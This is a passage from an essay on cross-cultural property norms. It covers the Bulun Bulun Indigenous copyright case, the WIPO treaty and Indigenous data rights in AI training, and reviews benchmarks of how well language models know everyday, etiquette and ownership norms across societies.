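No survey appears to have separated all these influences. Researchers could ask the same people whether it is wrong to copy a textbook they can afford, and then one that costs a month's pay. They could also compare students' answers before and after a course on citation. If the answers changed a good deal, money or teaching would partly explain what looked like a cultural attitude. Until someone does this, the popular claim remains mostly a guess. Existing surveys suggest that people differ less about whether to give credit than about how to give it.

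### The painting of the waterhole

Some communities restrict copying that Western law would let the author control or let anyone do. The Federal Court of Australia had to decide how to treat such a restriction in *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998).

John Bulun Bulun was a leading artist of the Ganalbingu people in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia. In 1978, with permission from senior Ganalbingu, he painted *Magpie Geese and Water Lilies at the Waterhole*. The painting draws on ritual knowledge about Djulibinyamurr, the waterhole from which his ancestors and their creator, a long-necked tortoise, are said to have emerged. In his evidence, Bulun Bulun described the painting as part of his "bundle of rights in the land". Owning the land also carried a duty to make such paintings, and copying one without permission was like harming the land.

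Ganalbingu law, as witnesses described it, had different rules for different uses. Bulun Bulun could sell the painting and keep the money. He could probably let a publisher reproduce it in an art book without consulting anyone. But all the traditional owners of the land would have to agree before he could let a company mass-produce it.

R & T Textiles had imported about 7,600 metres of fabric that reproduced much of the painting, and had sold more than half of it. When Bulun Bulun sued in 1996, the company admitted infringing his copyright, said it had done so unknowingly, and withdrew the fabric. It later consented to a permanent ban on further copying.

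That settled the artist's claim, but George Milpurrurru, the most senior Ganalbingu man, continued with a claim on behalf of the whole group. He wanted the court to recognise that the Ganalbingu also owned the copyright in equity, the branch of law that can require a legal owner to hold property for someone else's benefit.

Justice von Doussa refused. Copyright in Australia exists only under a statute, which makes the author the owner. Joint authors must each help to produce the work, and supplying the knowledge behind it is not enough. Bulun Bulun had not created a trust for the group either, since he had sold the painting for his own benefit and nobody claimed that this broke Ganalbingu law. The court also had no power in these proceedings to decide whether the group held native title to the land. The judge added that treating art as part of land ownership would probably conflict with a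 basic principle of Australian law.

However, the judge found that Bulun Bulun owed the Ganalbingu a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act in another's interests, like the one a solicitor owes a client. The senior Ganalbingu had let him use their ritual knowledge because they trusted him to protect it. He therefore could not exploit the painting in ways that broke Ganalbingu law, and he had to take reasonable steps against anyone who infringed the copyright. Because he had already sued the company, the group needed no further remedy, and the court dismissed its claim.

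If an artist in this position refused to act, the judge thought the clan could go to court itself. In an extreme case, a court might treat the artist as holding the copyright on the clan's behalf.

| Use of the painting | Australian copyright law | Ganalbingu law, according to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the original | The artist may sell it | The artist may sell it and keep the money |
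| Reproducing it in an art book | The artist must agree | The artist must agree, but probably need not consult others |
| Printing it on fabric | The artist must agree | All the traditional owners must agree |
| Printing it on fabric after copyright expires | Anyone may do it | Presumably, all the traditional owners must still agree |

The fiduciary duty brings the two systems closer, but it leaves a large gap because the judge treated Ganalbingu law as a fact about the artist's relationship with his people, not as law that binds outsiders. Under this reasoning, a stranger who saw the painting in a book and made a new picture from the same story, without copying the artist's work closely, would probably owe the Ganalbingu nothing.

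The ruling is also less secure than it might seem. The company took no part in the trial, so only government lawyers opposed the claim in court. Because Bulun Bulun had already fulfilled his duty, the judge did not have to test the remedies he said could apply in other cases.

### A treaty about patents

On 24 May 2024, the member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted a treaty meant to address part of this problem. It covers genetic resources, such as plants with medical uses, and the traditional knowledge associated with them.

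According to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, the treaty requires patent applicants to disclose the country of origin, or another source, of any genetic resources their invention is based on. If the invention is based on associated traditional knowledge, they must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided it. For example, if a company wanted to patent a burn cream based on a plant that villagers have long used for burns, it would have to name the villagers' community in its application.

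Disclosure could help a patent examiner discover that a remedy isn't new, and help a community find out about the application. But an applicant can name a community without getting its consent. The disclosure rule also applies only to patents, so it would not have covered fabric printed with a clan's painting.

The treaty will come into force three months after 15 countries have joined. Only four had joined by WIPO's assembly in July 2026, according to ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly*, which also describes diplomatic hints of concern about the treaty's future. In *Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge Treaty*, Wendland calls on a core group of friendly countries to bring the treaty into force and protect it from those trying to undermine it.

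### Music, languages and AI training

Neither copyright nor the treaty covers everything that a community might want to control. A list of words in an Indigenous language may have no author, and training an AI model on it doesn't require a patent. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 in an attempt to fill this gap. Under these principles, data about Indigenous peoples should benefit them, and they should have authority over how others use it. Those who use the data should be accountable to them and put their rights and wellbeing first.

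The principles are not law, so a company has to follow them only if a contract, funder or archive requires it. They also conflict with the common assumption in data science that data is most useful when anyone can reuse it.

This conflict has reached the music industry. *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights* (Husband, 2026) reports alarm among Indigenous artists and intellectual property experts about AI scraping of Māori, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander music. Scraping means using software to copy material from websites in bulk. In November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig objected more broadly to AI systems that extract and commodify Indigenous knowledge without consent. She draws on a Māori view of information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, which people should look after rather than own (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s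 grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

If people are guardians of a song rather than its owners, one singer may not have the authority to license it. Suppose a singer uploads a recording of a tribe's traditional lament and agrees to let an AI company train on it. The company may have all the permission copyright law requires, while the tribe thinks the singer had no authority to give it.

Leaving Indigenous music and languages out of AI training data would also do serious harm, because speakers of those languages would get worse translation and speech recognition. Many of the critics, however, want control rather than exclusion. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) describes the conclusions of a meeting that UNESCO, Microsoft and the research group The GovLab convened in New York. The conclusions include a proposal for "data commons", through which communities would set the conditions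 for using their linguistic and cultural data. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) draws on Indigenous activists in Mexico to defend a collective right to decide which technologies people use for their languages, including whether a language enters an AI model and on what terms.

Someone has to exercise a collective right, and deciding who is harder for a language than for a painting. Ganalbingu witnesses could say who had to agree before anyone printed the waterhole painting on fabric. A language may have thousands of speakers in different countries, some of whom want it in every chatbot while others want to keep it out. The CARE principles assign authority to Indigenous peoples but don't specify who may speak for them.

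### Why "publicly available" is not permission

AI developers often describe their training data as publicly available. This means that people can access the data, whether or not anyone has agreed to a particular use of it.

People seem to care whether a work was used with permission, even when no clan or tribe is involved. In *Not All Authors Are Equal*, participants judged someone who plagiarised a poem from a blog more harshly than someone who used a poem by a friend or ChatGPT. The friend had given permission, while the blogger had only posted the poem. In two further experiments that varied permission directly, participants were harsher when the friend or blogger had refused permission than when they had granted it. When everyone had granted it, the source no longer affected their judgments.

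Bulun Bulun's painting was also available in this sense, since a museum had bought it and an art book had reproduced it with his consent. The judge thought this ruled out any argument that the imagery was too secret for Bulun Bulun to have owned the painting for himself. Although publication let outsiders see the painting, it did not settle whether they could print it on fabric, and Bulun Bulun still had a duty to protect it from misuse.

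Not all old or traditional works are restricted, however. Chinese publishers freely reprinted the classics, and Shen Zhou tolerated even forgeries of his own paintings. A work's age and visibility are therefore poor evidence of what others may do with it.

The absence of a complaint does not show that a developer had permission to scrape a website, or that the robot had permission to take a tool from a bench. The people with a claim to a song may not know that anyone has copied it, or may have no way to object. To represent what is permitted, a learned property model would have to record who agreed, to which use, and whether they had the authority to agree.

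An assistant can apply this distinction without knowing every community's rules. It can usually help a user understand the waterhole painting in an art book. If the user wants to put the painting on T-shirts, the assistant should explain that the artist's permission may not be enough, and suggest asking the artist or a local art centre who else has to agree.

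## How well language models know everyday norms in different societies

An assistant that advises someone about a relative's request or a clan's painting needs to know how norms differ between societies. Nobody appears to have measured how well language models know property norms across many societies. Several research groups have tested models on everyday behaviour and etiquette, including gifts, shared meals and visits, and the results give some idea of how well models might know property norms.

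### Ratings from 90 societies

The broadest comparison uses the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. Participants rated 15 behaviours, such as singing or arguing, in each of 10 situations, such as a party or a restaurant. This gives 150 scenarios, rated from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario. Newer models already exist, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, which the researchers used to review drafts of their paper.

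The survey samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of a society's participants were students. But differences between societies on questions such as belief in God closely matched those in representative surveys, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its accuracy.

The models were good at judging which scenarios people in a given society find more acceptable. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the survey results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But this is an easier test than predicting differences between societies, because a model can do well without knowing anything about a particular society. Almost everywhere, for example, people find laughing more acceptable at a party than at a funeral.

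### Two ways to get the differences wrong

A model can misjudge how much societies differ, or which societies are stricter. Eriksson and colleagues measured the first error with compression, the spread of the model's estimates across societies divided by the spread in the survey. They measured the second by correlating the model's estimates with the survey averages across societies, separately for each scenario.

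The following numbers are invented. Suppose people in four societies rate how appropriate it is to borrow a neighbour's idle ladder without asking, and two models estimate their ratings.

| Society | Survey average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Second | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
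| Compression | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with survey | | 1 | 0.2 |

Both models' estimates vary half as much between societies as the true values do. Doubling Model A's estimates would make them exactly right, but doubling Model B's would raise the sum of its squared errors from 5.25 to 8. Even without doubling, Model B's estimates are slightly less accurate than guessing 0 for every society, which would give a sum of 5.

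The real models were more like Model B. If a model gets the average across societies right, its squared error, relative to giving every society that average, is

1 + c² − 2rc

where *c* is compression and *r* is the correlation. The last column below applies this formula to the published averages.

| Model | Compression | Correlation | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
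| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The last column is rough because accuracy varied a good deal between scenarios, but it suggests that the models' knowledge of particular societies reduced the error by at most about a tenth. Random noise in the survey and in the models' answers only partly explains why the reduction was so small. After Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this noise, the correlations were still only 0.26 to 0.40.

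The models' ratings varied more across scenarios within a society than the survey's did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme ratings alone doesn't explain why their estimates for different societies were so close together. Those estimates understate how much societies differ. Stretching them to match the real spread would still be a mistake, because a model that can't predict which societies are stricter should give similar estimates for all of them.

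### Kissing, talking and bargaining

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey results at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking. The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of a scenario would see as its main problem. In all four models, accuracy was higher for scenarios that more people called vulgar, even after the researchers controlled for how much societies differed. It was not reliably higher for scenarios that people called inconsiderate.

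None of the 15 behaviours concerns owning, lending or sharing things, so any conclusion from them about property norms is a guess. Bargaining comes closest, and GPT-5's correlation there was only 0.12. People who object to a cousin taking a motor would presumably call it inconsiderate rather than vulgar, so models may know property norms about as poorly as they know norms for talking.

The models also made smaller errors for more developed societies. The correlation between their error and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy, was between −0.52 and −0.77. However, more developed societies also tended to have less unusual norms and ratings that varied more between scenarios, and both properties were associated with smaller errors. Adjusting for these properties removed most of the relationship with development, and in some models all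 of it. Development is closely correlated with how much a society's ratings vary, so the data can't cleanly separate the two.

Norms also change over time, as kerekere seems to have done in Fiji. Eriksson and colleagues compared the survey with one from about 20 years earlier and asked the models to estimate ratings for both periods. Gemini got the direction of change right 65% of the time, and the other three models between 46% and 52%. Guessing that every scenario had become more acceptable would have been right 56% of the time.

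### Asking in Arabic, or naming no society

All these prompts were in English, which might have limited how much of their knowledge the models used, so the researchers repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in local languages. Correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' answers differed more between societies. Claude's compression improved from 0.41 to 0.82, meaning that the differences it predicted between societies were much closer to the right size. But its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so it was hardly better at identifying which societies were stricter.

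Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a good test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so its wording can't explain differences between their answers. If a model fully captured these differences, its estimated difference between the countries would rise by one point for each one-point rise in the survey difference. Across the four models, the estimate changed by between −0.02 and 0.10 points in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. A model that answers in Arabic has therefore not necessarily adapted to the user's country.

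When a prompt names no society, most of these models give ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. The exception was Claude, whose ratings were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. But when the models' default ratings were compared with surveyed norms from 90 societies, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest, so even an American user may get ratings that don't match American norms.

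### Gifts, meals and visits

Etiquette tests are more relevant to property because they include giving things and sharing food. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to turn advice about 75 countries into about 2,600 short stories. The advice came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and covers gifts, eating, visits and basic manners. Each story ends with a question about whether someone behaved acceptably, which the model being tested answers with yes, no or neither. In one story, a dinner guest eats everything on his plate. The correct answer for Egypt is no, because guests there should leave a little food as a sign of abundance.

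With each story, the model receives the exact rule, the country and a general value such as respect for the host, or only the country. In 2024, the best models answered correctly for 51% to 56% of stories when they received only the country. They did worst on stories about gifts, which Rao and colleagues attribute to detailed rules about the number, colour and presentation of gifts.

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) report the latest overall scores in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8% when given the exact rule and 65.3% when given only the country. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.5% and 55.9%. Singh and colleagues argue that the country-only scores, which look like little progress, are misleading because of the stories whose correct answer is "neither".

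One of the original stories with the correct answer "neither" is about sharing. Alex is having lunch at a friend's house in Mexico and offers some of the meal to another friend who turns up. The rule attached to the story is about complimenting the food, so it doesn't apply. A model given only the word "Mexico" can't infer which rule the test uses, and "yes" would be a sensible answer.

Such stories make up 30.5% of the test, and with only a country name, Gemini got none of them right. Its correct answers must all have come from the other 69.5%, so on those stories it was right

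0.653 / 0.695 ≈ 94%

of the time. A reader who saw only the score of 65.3% would badly underestimate how well Gemini judged whether someone had followed or broken a norm.

This high figure is compatible with the weak correlations in the 90-society study. Many rules of etiquette hold in many countries, so a model can correctly rate a guest's praise for the food as acceptable in Mexico without any information specific to Mexico. NormAd also draws on a published English-language guide, which is more likely to describe a notable custom than an ordinary one. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also newer than the Gemini model in the 90-society study.

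A single answer per country also hides disagreement within that country. In the Cultural Atlas itself, Scroope's *Indian Culture* warns that regions, religions and language groups in India differ over what counts as respectful, and advises readers to ask or watch the people around them.

Another collection, *EtiCor* (Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi, 2023), has about 36,000 statements about etiquette, sorted by region. Models of the time did best on North America and Europe. *EtiCor++* (Dwivedi, Singh and Modi, 2025) expanded the collection to 47,720 statements, about half of them concerning visits. Asked whether each statement was acceptable in its region, GPT-4o was right 42% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 40%. These appear to be the latest scores, but they are hard to interpret because random guessing would give about 50%, so the prompt or the scoring may be at fault.

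A second, more informative task in EtiCor++ required models to identify which region a piece of etiquette came from. When they were wrong, three of the five models most often chose the North America and Europe region, which accounted for 65% of Gemini's wrong answers. Llama 3.1 most often chose East Asia, and Gemma 2 most often chose India.

EtiCor++ treats the Middle East and Africa as one region and leaves out practices specific to certain religions or tribes, which would probably exclude the sharing rules of the Hadza or the !Kung. The categories in both collections are mostly about being a good guest, host or colleague, so they are a poor test of whether a model knows when an owner may refuse a request.

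### When the question changes the answer

Critics of cultural tests argue that the scores depend too much on how researchers ask the questions. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Khan and others, which found that small changes to a prompt, or to how a model selects its words, can matter more than any real difference between cultures.

In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models norms that they had labelled as either universal, such as the ban on torture, or specific to one of 49 countries. When asked to label each norm themselves, some models called many universal norms specific (GPT-4.1 did so 70% of the time), but none called more than 8% of specific norms universal. When the researchers instead asked about candidate countries one at a time, the main error reversed. Models almost never tied a universal norm to a country, but some linked up to a third of specific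 norms to a country other than the one on record.

Part of this reversal may come from the scoring. One of the norms is the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. Japan has the same rule, but ScopeBench counts an error if a model attributes it to Japanese culture. Property norms would cause the same problem, since peoples in many countries have some form of demand sharing.

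Doing well on such a test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in conversation. Six models labelled more than 97% of norms correctly. Yet when they were asked to assess plausible but false statements about norms, they accepted the falsehood or added a new one 40% to 42% of the time, as judged by GPT-5.5.

The main findings of the 90-society study held up better. Eriksson and colleagues tried a more direct question and a scale from 0 to 100, but compression stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 across all the models and wordings, and the correlations remained weak. So format effects are a good reason to distrust a single score from a single prompt, but they probably don't explain why the models make societies look too similar.

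### A norm against a preference

Even a model that knew every local norm would need to decide what to say when a user would rather not follow one. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested this in *Whose Norms?* with a benchmark called PACT. In each scenario, someone's personal preference conflicts with a norm of the country they are in, and the model chooses between them. For example, a diner in the United States can leave the expected tip of 15% to 20% or round the bill up to the nearest dollar.

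The models, most of them small, differed sharply in how often they followed the norm. Mistral almost always did, and Qwen and DeepSeek usually did. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini favored the preference over the norm more often than the others. All of the models favored the preference more often when it concerned identity or health than when it concerned convenience.

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do and what would be appropriate. People agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, but the models allowed personal preferences least when both people in a scenario came from the same country. The models may therefore apply a norm most strictly in cases where locals disagree about following it.

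Models often picked the same option as most people, but their answers only weakly reflected how divided people were. The researchers had each model answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, then checked whether its answers varied most on the scenarios that people disagreed about most. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini.

The Lavena man who gave relatives money but thought kerekere had no place in business faced this kind of conflict. A model that always favours the norm would advise him to keep giving, and one that favours preferences would advise him to stop. Either model's advice could sound confident, even though his own neighbours might disagree about what he should do.

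### Why models misjudge societies

The most common explanation is that models learn from unrepresentative text. Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi cite figures showing that 93% of active editors of English Wikipedia articles had Western origins. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so models learn these differences better (they cite *Which Humans?* (2023) by Atari and others, among other work). This would explain why models know norms about kissing better than norms about talking. Travel writers might warn readers not to kiss in public, but they have little reason to mention where people may talk.

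The amount of text may not be the whole explanation, though. Most of the difference in how well models did on more and less developed societies disappeared after adjustment, even though less developed societies probably supply less text. The evidence that the amount of text matters is also indirect, because none of these studies trained a model on different text to see what would change.

Another possible cause is feedback from annotators, who judge a model's answers during later training. Borah and colleagues compared models before and after such training. Llama became much more willing to allow personal preferences, while Mistral and DeepSeek became more inclined to follow norms. Rao and colleagues found that better training on preferences raised a large model's accuracy, but that the best models still did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones. These results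 suggest that later training matters, but they don't show that annotators passed on their own norms, since neither study compared annotators from different societies.

A third possibility is that models know more than the prompts bring out. GPT-5.4's correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.27 when the prompts were in local languages, which partly supports this. But Eriksson and colleagues' analyses can't distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge the prompts didn't bring out. For Algeria and Saudi Arabia, missing knowledge seems more likely, because neither language helped.

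Models do much better when told the rule. Singh and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on only the stories in which someone had followed or broken a norm, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.57 when given just the country and 0.96 when given the rule. Its main difficulty with etiquette was therefore knowing the local norm rather than applying it.

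## Language models' own judgments of ownership and sharing

People often describe a property dispute to an assistant without saying where they live, so its answer depends on its own default judgment of who owns what. Xiao and colleagues measured such judgments with the Competing Ownership Attribution Task, a set of 42 short disputes in which two to four parties have a plausible claim to the same thing. In one, someone borrows a music box and sells it to an unsuspecting buyer. In another, someone weaves a rabbit from grass that another person supplied.

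The researchers gave the disputes to 108 adults in China and to 24 model configurations, each a particular model with particular settings. Each configuration judged every dispute five times. People and models divided 100 points among the claimants to rate how strongly the thing belonged to each. All the prompts were in Chinese and asked for a judgment based on the facts given, not a legal ruling.

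### Measuring how far apart two answers are

To compare two answers, Xiao and colleagues use total variation distance, the share of the points that would have to move to make the answers identical:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares that the two answers give to claimant *i*. Suppose a person gives the rabbit's maker 90 points and the supplier of the grass 10, while a model gives them 60 and 40. The distance is

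½ × (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3

and the similarity is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Across all the disputes, the average similarity was 0.70 between two people, 0.70 between a person and a model, and 0.83 between two models. This measure rewards compromise, so a model can score as well as another person would without judging ownership the same way. If half of all people gave all the points to one claimant and half gave them all to the other, two people picked at random would be 0.5 apart on average. A model that always split the points evenly would also be 0.5 from everybody, even though nobody agreed with it.

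Thirty of the 42 disputes have two claimants. In those disputes, the median human answer has the smallest possible average distance from everyone's answers, so a model that always gave it would score at least as well as people do. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't show that models capture the range of human opinion.

The models tended to compromise. On an evenness scale from 0 (one claimant gets everything) to 1 (all get the same), their answers averaged 0.79 and people's 0.51. With two claimants, those values correspond to splits of about 76 to 24 and 89 to 11. The models' answers also varied only about a third as much as people's along the main dimensions on which people disagreed.

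### When people disagree and models don't

Xiao and colleagues sorted the disputes by whether the answers clustered around one judgment, formed separate groups or were scattered.

| Pattern of answers | Disputes, among people | Disputes, among models |
|---|---|---|
| One shared judgment | 18 | 28 |
| Distinct groups | 14 | 5 |
| Scattered | 10 | 9 |

No dispute divided both people and models into distinct groups. In 11 of the 14 disputes that divided people this way, the models all made the same judgment.

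One of these disputes concerns a sword that somebody forges from another person's iron. One group of people gave the maker about 14 of 100 points, and a larger group gave about 70. The models all gave 70, which matches the majority but leaves out the minority's view. In another dispute, a couple have shared a tent that one of them bought. One group of people gave the buyer about half the points, and another gave the buyer all of them. The models all gave the buyer 70, an answer typical of neither group. That answer implies that the partner owns nearly a third of the tent, and it hides the disagreement over whether the partner owns half or nothing.

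Models can also disagree with each other when people agree. In one case, someone digs a piece of amber out of a beach, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and another person finds it. People mostly gave the second person all 100 points, just as the court awarded the fox to the man who shot it. One group of models gave the second person 70 points, and another gave only 40.

In disputes between a maker and the supplier of the material, changing the material from grass to gold led people to cut the maker's share by 43 points on average, while models cut it by 21. Both seem to give the supplier a stronger claim when the material is valuable. The objects and the work also changed, from weaving a rabbit to making a necklace, so the value of the material may not explain the whole drop.

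Models also responded differently from people to neighbours' views about who owns something. In one dispute, someone inherits a remote cottage, but another person who believes it is abandoned lives there for years and repairs it, and the neighbours come to see that person as the owner. People typically gave the heir 89 points, while models gave 45. Across related disputes, models gave the later holder 16 more points when the public recognised that person as the owner, whereas people gave about 4 fewer. If ownership is defined as a socially recognised relation, the models followed that definition more closely than people did.

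### Is this a Western skew?

Xiao and colleagues tested people only in China, and nobody appears to have given the task to Americans or Europeans, so it is unclear whether the models applied Western ideas to Chinese disputes. The models' smaller cut to the maker's share between grass and gold would look like a Western skew if Americans cut it by about 20 points, but it would be a peculiarity of the models if Americans cut it by 43 points, as the Chinese participants did. The earlier experiment in which American adults awarded a gold artwork to the man who shaped it is weak evidence of a Western skew, because it used a different story and question.

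The comparison between Chinese and American models is inconclusive. Xiao and colleagues also calculated how far each model's answers were from the full spread of human answers, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came closest, at 0.187. The published figures average 0.30 for the ten Chinese configurations and 0.36 for the fourteen American ones. Without the three worst American models, all small and fairly old, the American average falls to 0.33.

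A model made in China may not share Chinese people's values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries on two surveys of moral values. All 20 models answered more like the Americans. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced this skew only slightly. One of the questions that contributed most to it was about claiming government benefits one isn't entitled to, which the Chinese participants found easier to justify. A question about stealing property, in the same survey, was not among those that explained the skew.

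Haslett and colleagues also came across a complication. On one of the surveys, the average Chinese answer was slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. As with the children in Vanuatu and Rio, this can happen when people in one place disagree more among themselves. A fair test of Western skew in ownership would allow for this:

skew = [d(model, Chinese) − d(Chinese, Chinese)] − [d(model, American) − d(American, American)]

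A positive skew would mean that models fit Americans better than expected from the disagreement within each country. In Xiao and colleagues' results, the first bracket is 0.302 − 0.300, or only 0.002. The second bracket is unknown, so we can't tell from their study whether the skew is positive or negative.

### Simulated members of six societies

Another approach is to ask a model to play a member of a society that researchers find hard to reach. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, did this for the Hadza, the Aché, the Orma of Kenya, and the Machiguenga, Tsimané and Yanomami of the Amazon. Their software searched Google for each people's characteristics, and a language model condensed the results into a profile. They gave GPT-3.5 the profile and told it to answer as a typical member. It played the Dictator and Ultimatum Games for a stake described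 as a day's work, answering yes or no 100 times to each split from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

The published counts give little support to the researchers' conclusion that the simulated players broadly resemble real ones. In the Dictator Game, the six simulated groups together agreed to only 178 of 6,600 proposed splits, or under 3%, and the players representing the Yanomami agreed to 4 of 1,100. Real Tsimané most often gave away half, but the simulated Tsimané agreed to an even split 3 times in 100 and to giving nothing 21 times in 100.

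A real player can't refuse every split, because the money has to go to somebody. González Bonorino and colleagues interpret the Yanomami refusals as close to pure self-interest, but a selfish player would agree to give nothing, and the simulated Yanomami agreed to that only once in 100 tries. The wording of the question may partly explain the refusals. The player had to say whether it accepted a proposal to give "at most" a certain amount, so a "no" could mean that the amount was too large or too small.

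In the Ultimatum Game, simulated players were usually most willing to offer 60% of the stake. The most common offers in the field studies ranged from 15% among the Machiguenga to 50% among the Aché. The simulated players also rejected far more offers than real people did.

| People | Rejections by real players | Rejections of offers of 10–30% by simulated players |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 24% of all offers, 43% of low ones | 77% |
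| Machiguenga | 5% of all offers, 10% of low ones | 54% |
| Orma | 4% of all offers | 72% |
| Aché | None | 73% |
| Tsimané | None | 68% |
| Yanomami | No field data | 91% |

Among the five peoples with field data, the Hadza rejected the most offers both in reality and in the simulation. This is the best evidence that the simulation resembles reality, but it is weak. The simulated Hadza and Tsimané did not differ statistically significantly in the paper's pairwise tests, and the simulated Machiguenga rejected the fewest low offers, although the real Machiguenga rejected more than the Orma, Aché or Tsimané.

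González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections might reflect growing contact with markets, which recent web pages would describe. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 tends to reject offers regardless of the profile, since it rejected almost every offer of half or less when given no profile. The researchers report comparable results from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are also old models.

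The profiles are also a problem because, as the researchers acknowledge, most of the text behind them was written by people from WEIRD societies. The search results for the Hadza included Wikipedia, a blog post calling their lifestyle "depression-proof", and a conservation group's page that describes them as known for shunning material possessions. One simulated Hadza player turned down 60% of the stake, saying that receiving more than the other player would go against egalitarian values. In the token experiment, many real Hadza took enough food to end up with more than their campmate. The simulation seems to have reproduced an outsider's picture of people who share because they love equality, and to have left out the pressure to share and the hiding of goods.

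González Bonorino and colleagues also tested the endowment effect once, with a simulated Aché participant in a chat program that used other models. The participant said it would prefer palm pith to guava, but when given the guava it declined to swap, saying it was grateful for the gift and would share it. (Another passage in the paper reverses the two foods.) The researchers present this as a demonstration, not a finding about the Aché. A single refusal would be unremarkable even among the isolated Hadza, who traded about half the time, and the reply seems to reflect politeness more than attachment to the guava.

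Models also do not reliably show the endowment effect without a profile. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that under neutral wording, all the models it covers set lower prices for selling ordinary goods than for buying them, the reverse of the usual human pattern. How attached a simulated society appears to be to its possessions could therefore depend as much on the model and the wording as on the society being simulated.

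### Theft in 55 countries

No published test appears to have compared models with people in several countries on borrowing or on refusing a request. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest because it covers theft. It compared models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o with survey answers from 55 countries about when various acts are justifiable. The average error for stealing property was 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1, the third largest of all the topics.

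Terrorism and wife-beating were also among the ten hardest topics. A model whose ratings stay near the middle of the scale will make large errors on anything that people nearly everywhere condemn, so the figure may be weak evidence of cultural differences.

The question is also unsuited to measuring property norms, because the word "stealing" already implies that the taking was wrong. People in both imaginary villages could agree that stealing is never justifiable, but those in the second would still say that the cousin who took the idle motor didn't steal it.

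### The missing experiment

A better study would put the same scenarios about ownership and refusal to people in several societies and to current models. Eriksson and colleagues showed, using everyday behaviour, that a common set of scenarios lets researchers check whether a model understates the differences between societies and which societies it rates as stricter. For property, the scenarios would need to vary the facts that seem to matter.

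The motor could be one scenario. Its eight versions would vary whether the person who wants it is a cousin or a stranger, whether the owner needs it that day, and whether the person takes it without asking or asks and is refused. After each version, participants would say whose motor it is, whether the owner may refuse, and what should happen next. Other scenarios could use food, cash and things that belong to a group.

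Prompts about property should describe what happened without calling it theft or sharing. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six models moral dilemmas in nine languages. The models' answers differed more between languages when a dilemma involved unreliable institutions without naming the problem than when it was purely personal. When the prompt named the problem, this increase was no longer clear. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant, and Powdthavee had no human answers for comparison, which is a reason to test both wordings before trusting either. Dilemmas about favouring relatives over better-qualified people produced some of the smallest differences between languages. If models are as uniform about relatives' claims to property, they would miss much of how property norms differ between a Fijian village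 and an American suburb.

The participants should include Americans and Chinese people, to supply a value for the second bracket in the formula above. They should also include adults from places with strong sharing norms, such as Fijian villages and Hadza camps, with more than one community represented in each place. Some would need a different object, since an outboard motor means little to people who live far from water. Participants should answer in private and then guess what their neighbours would say, because people may privately reject a rule they follow in public.

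The samples need not be huge. With 100 people in each of two societies, the margin of error for the difference between the shares who say the owner may refuse is at most about

1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large difference, and 400 people in each society would halve the margin.

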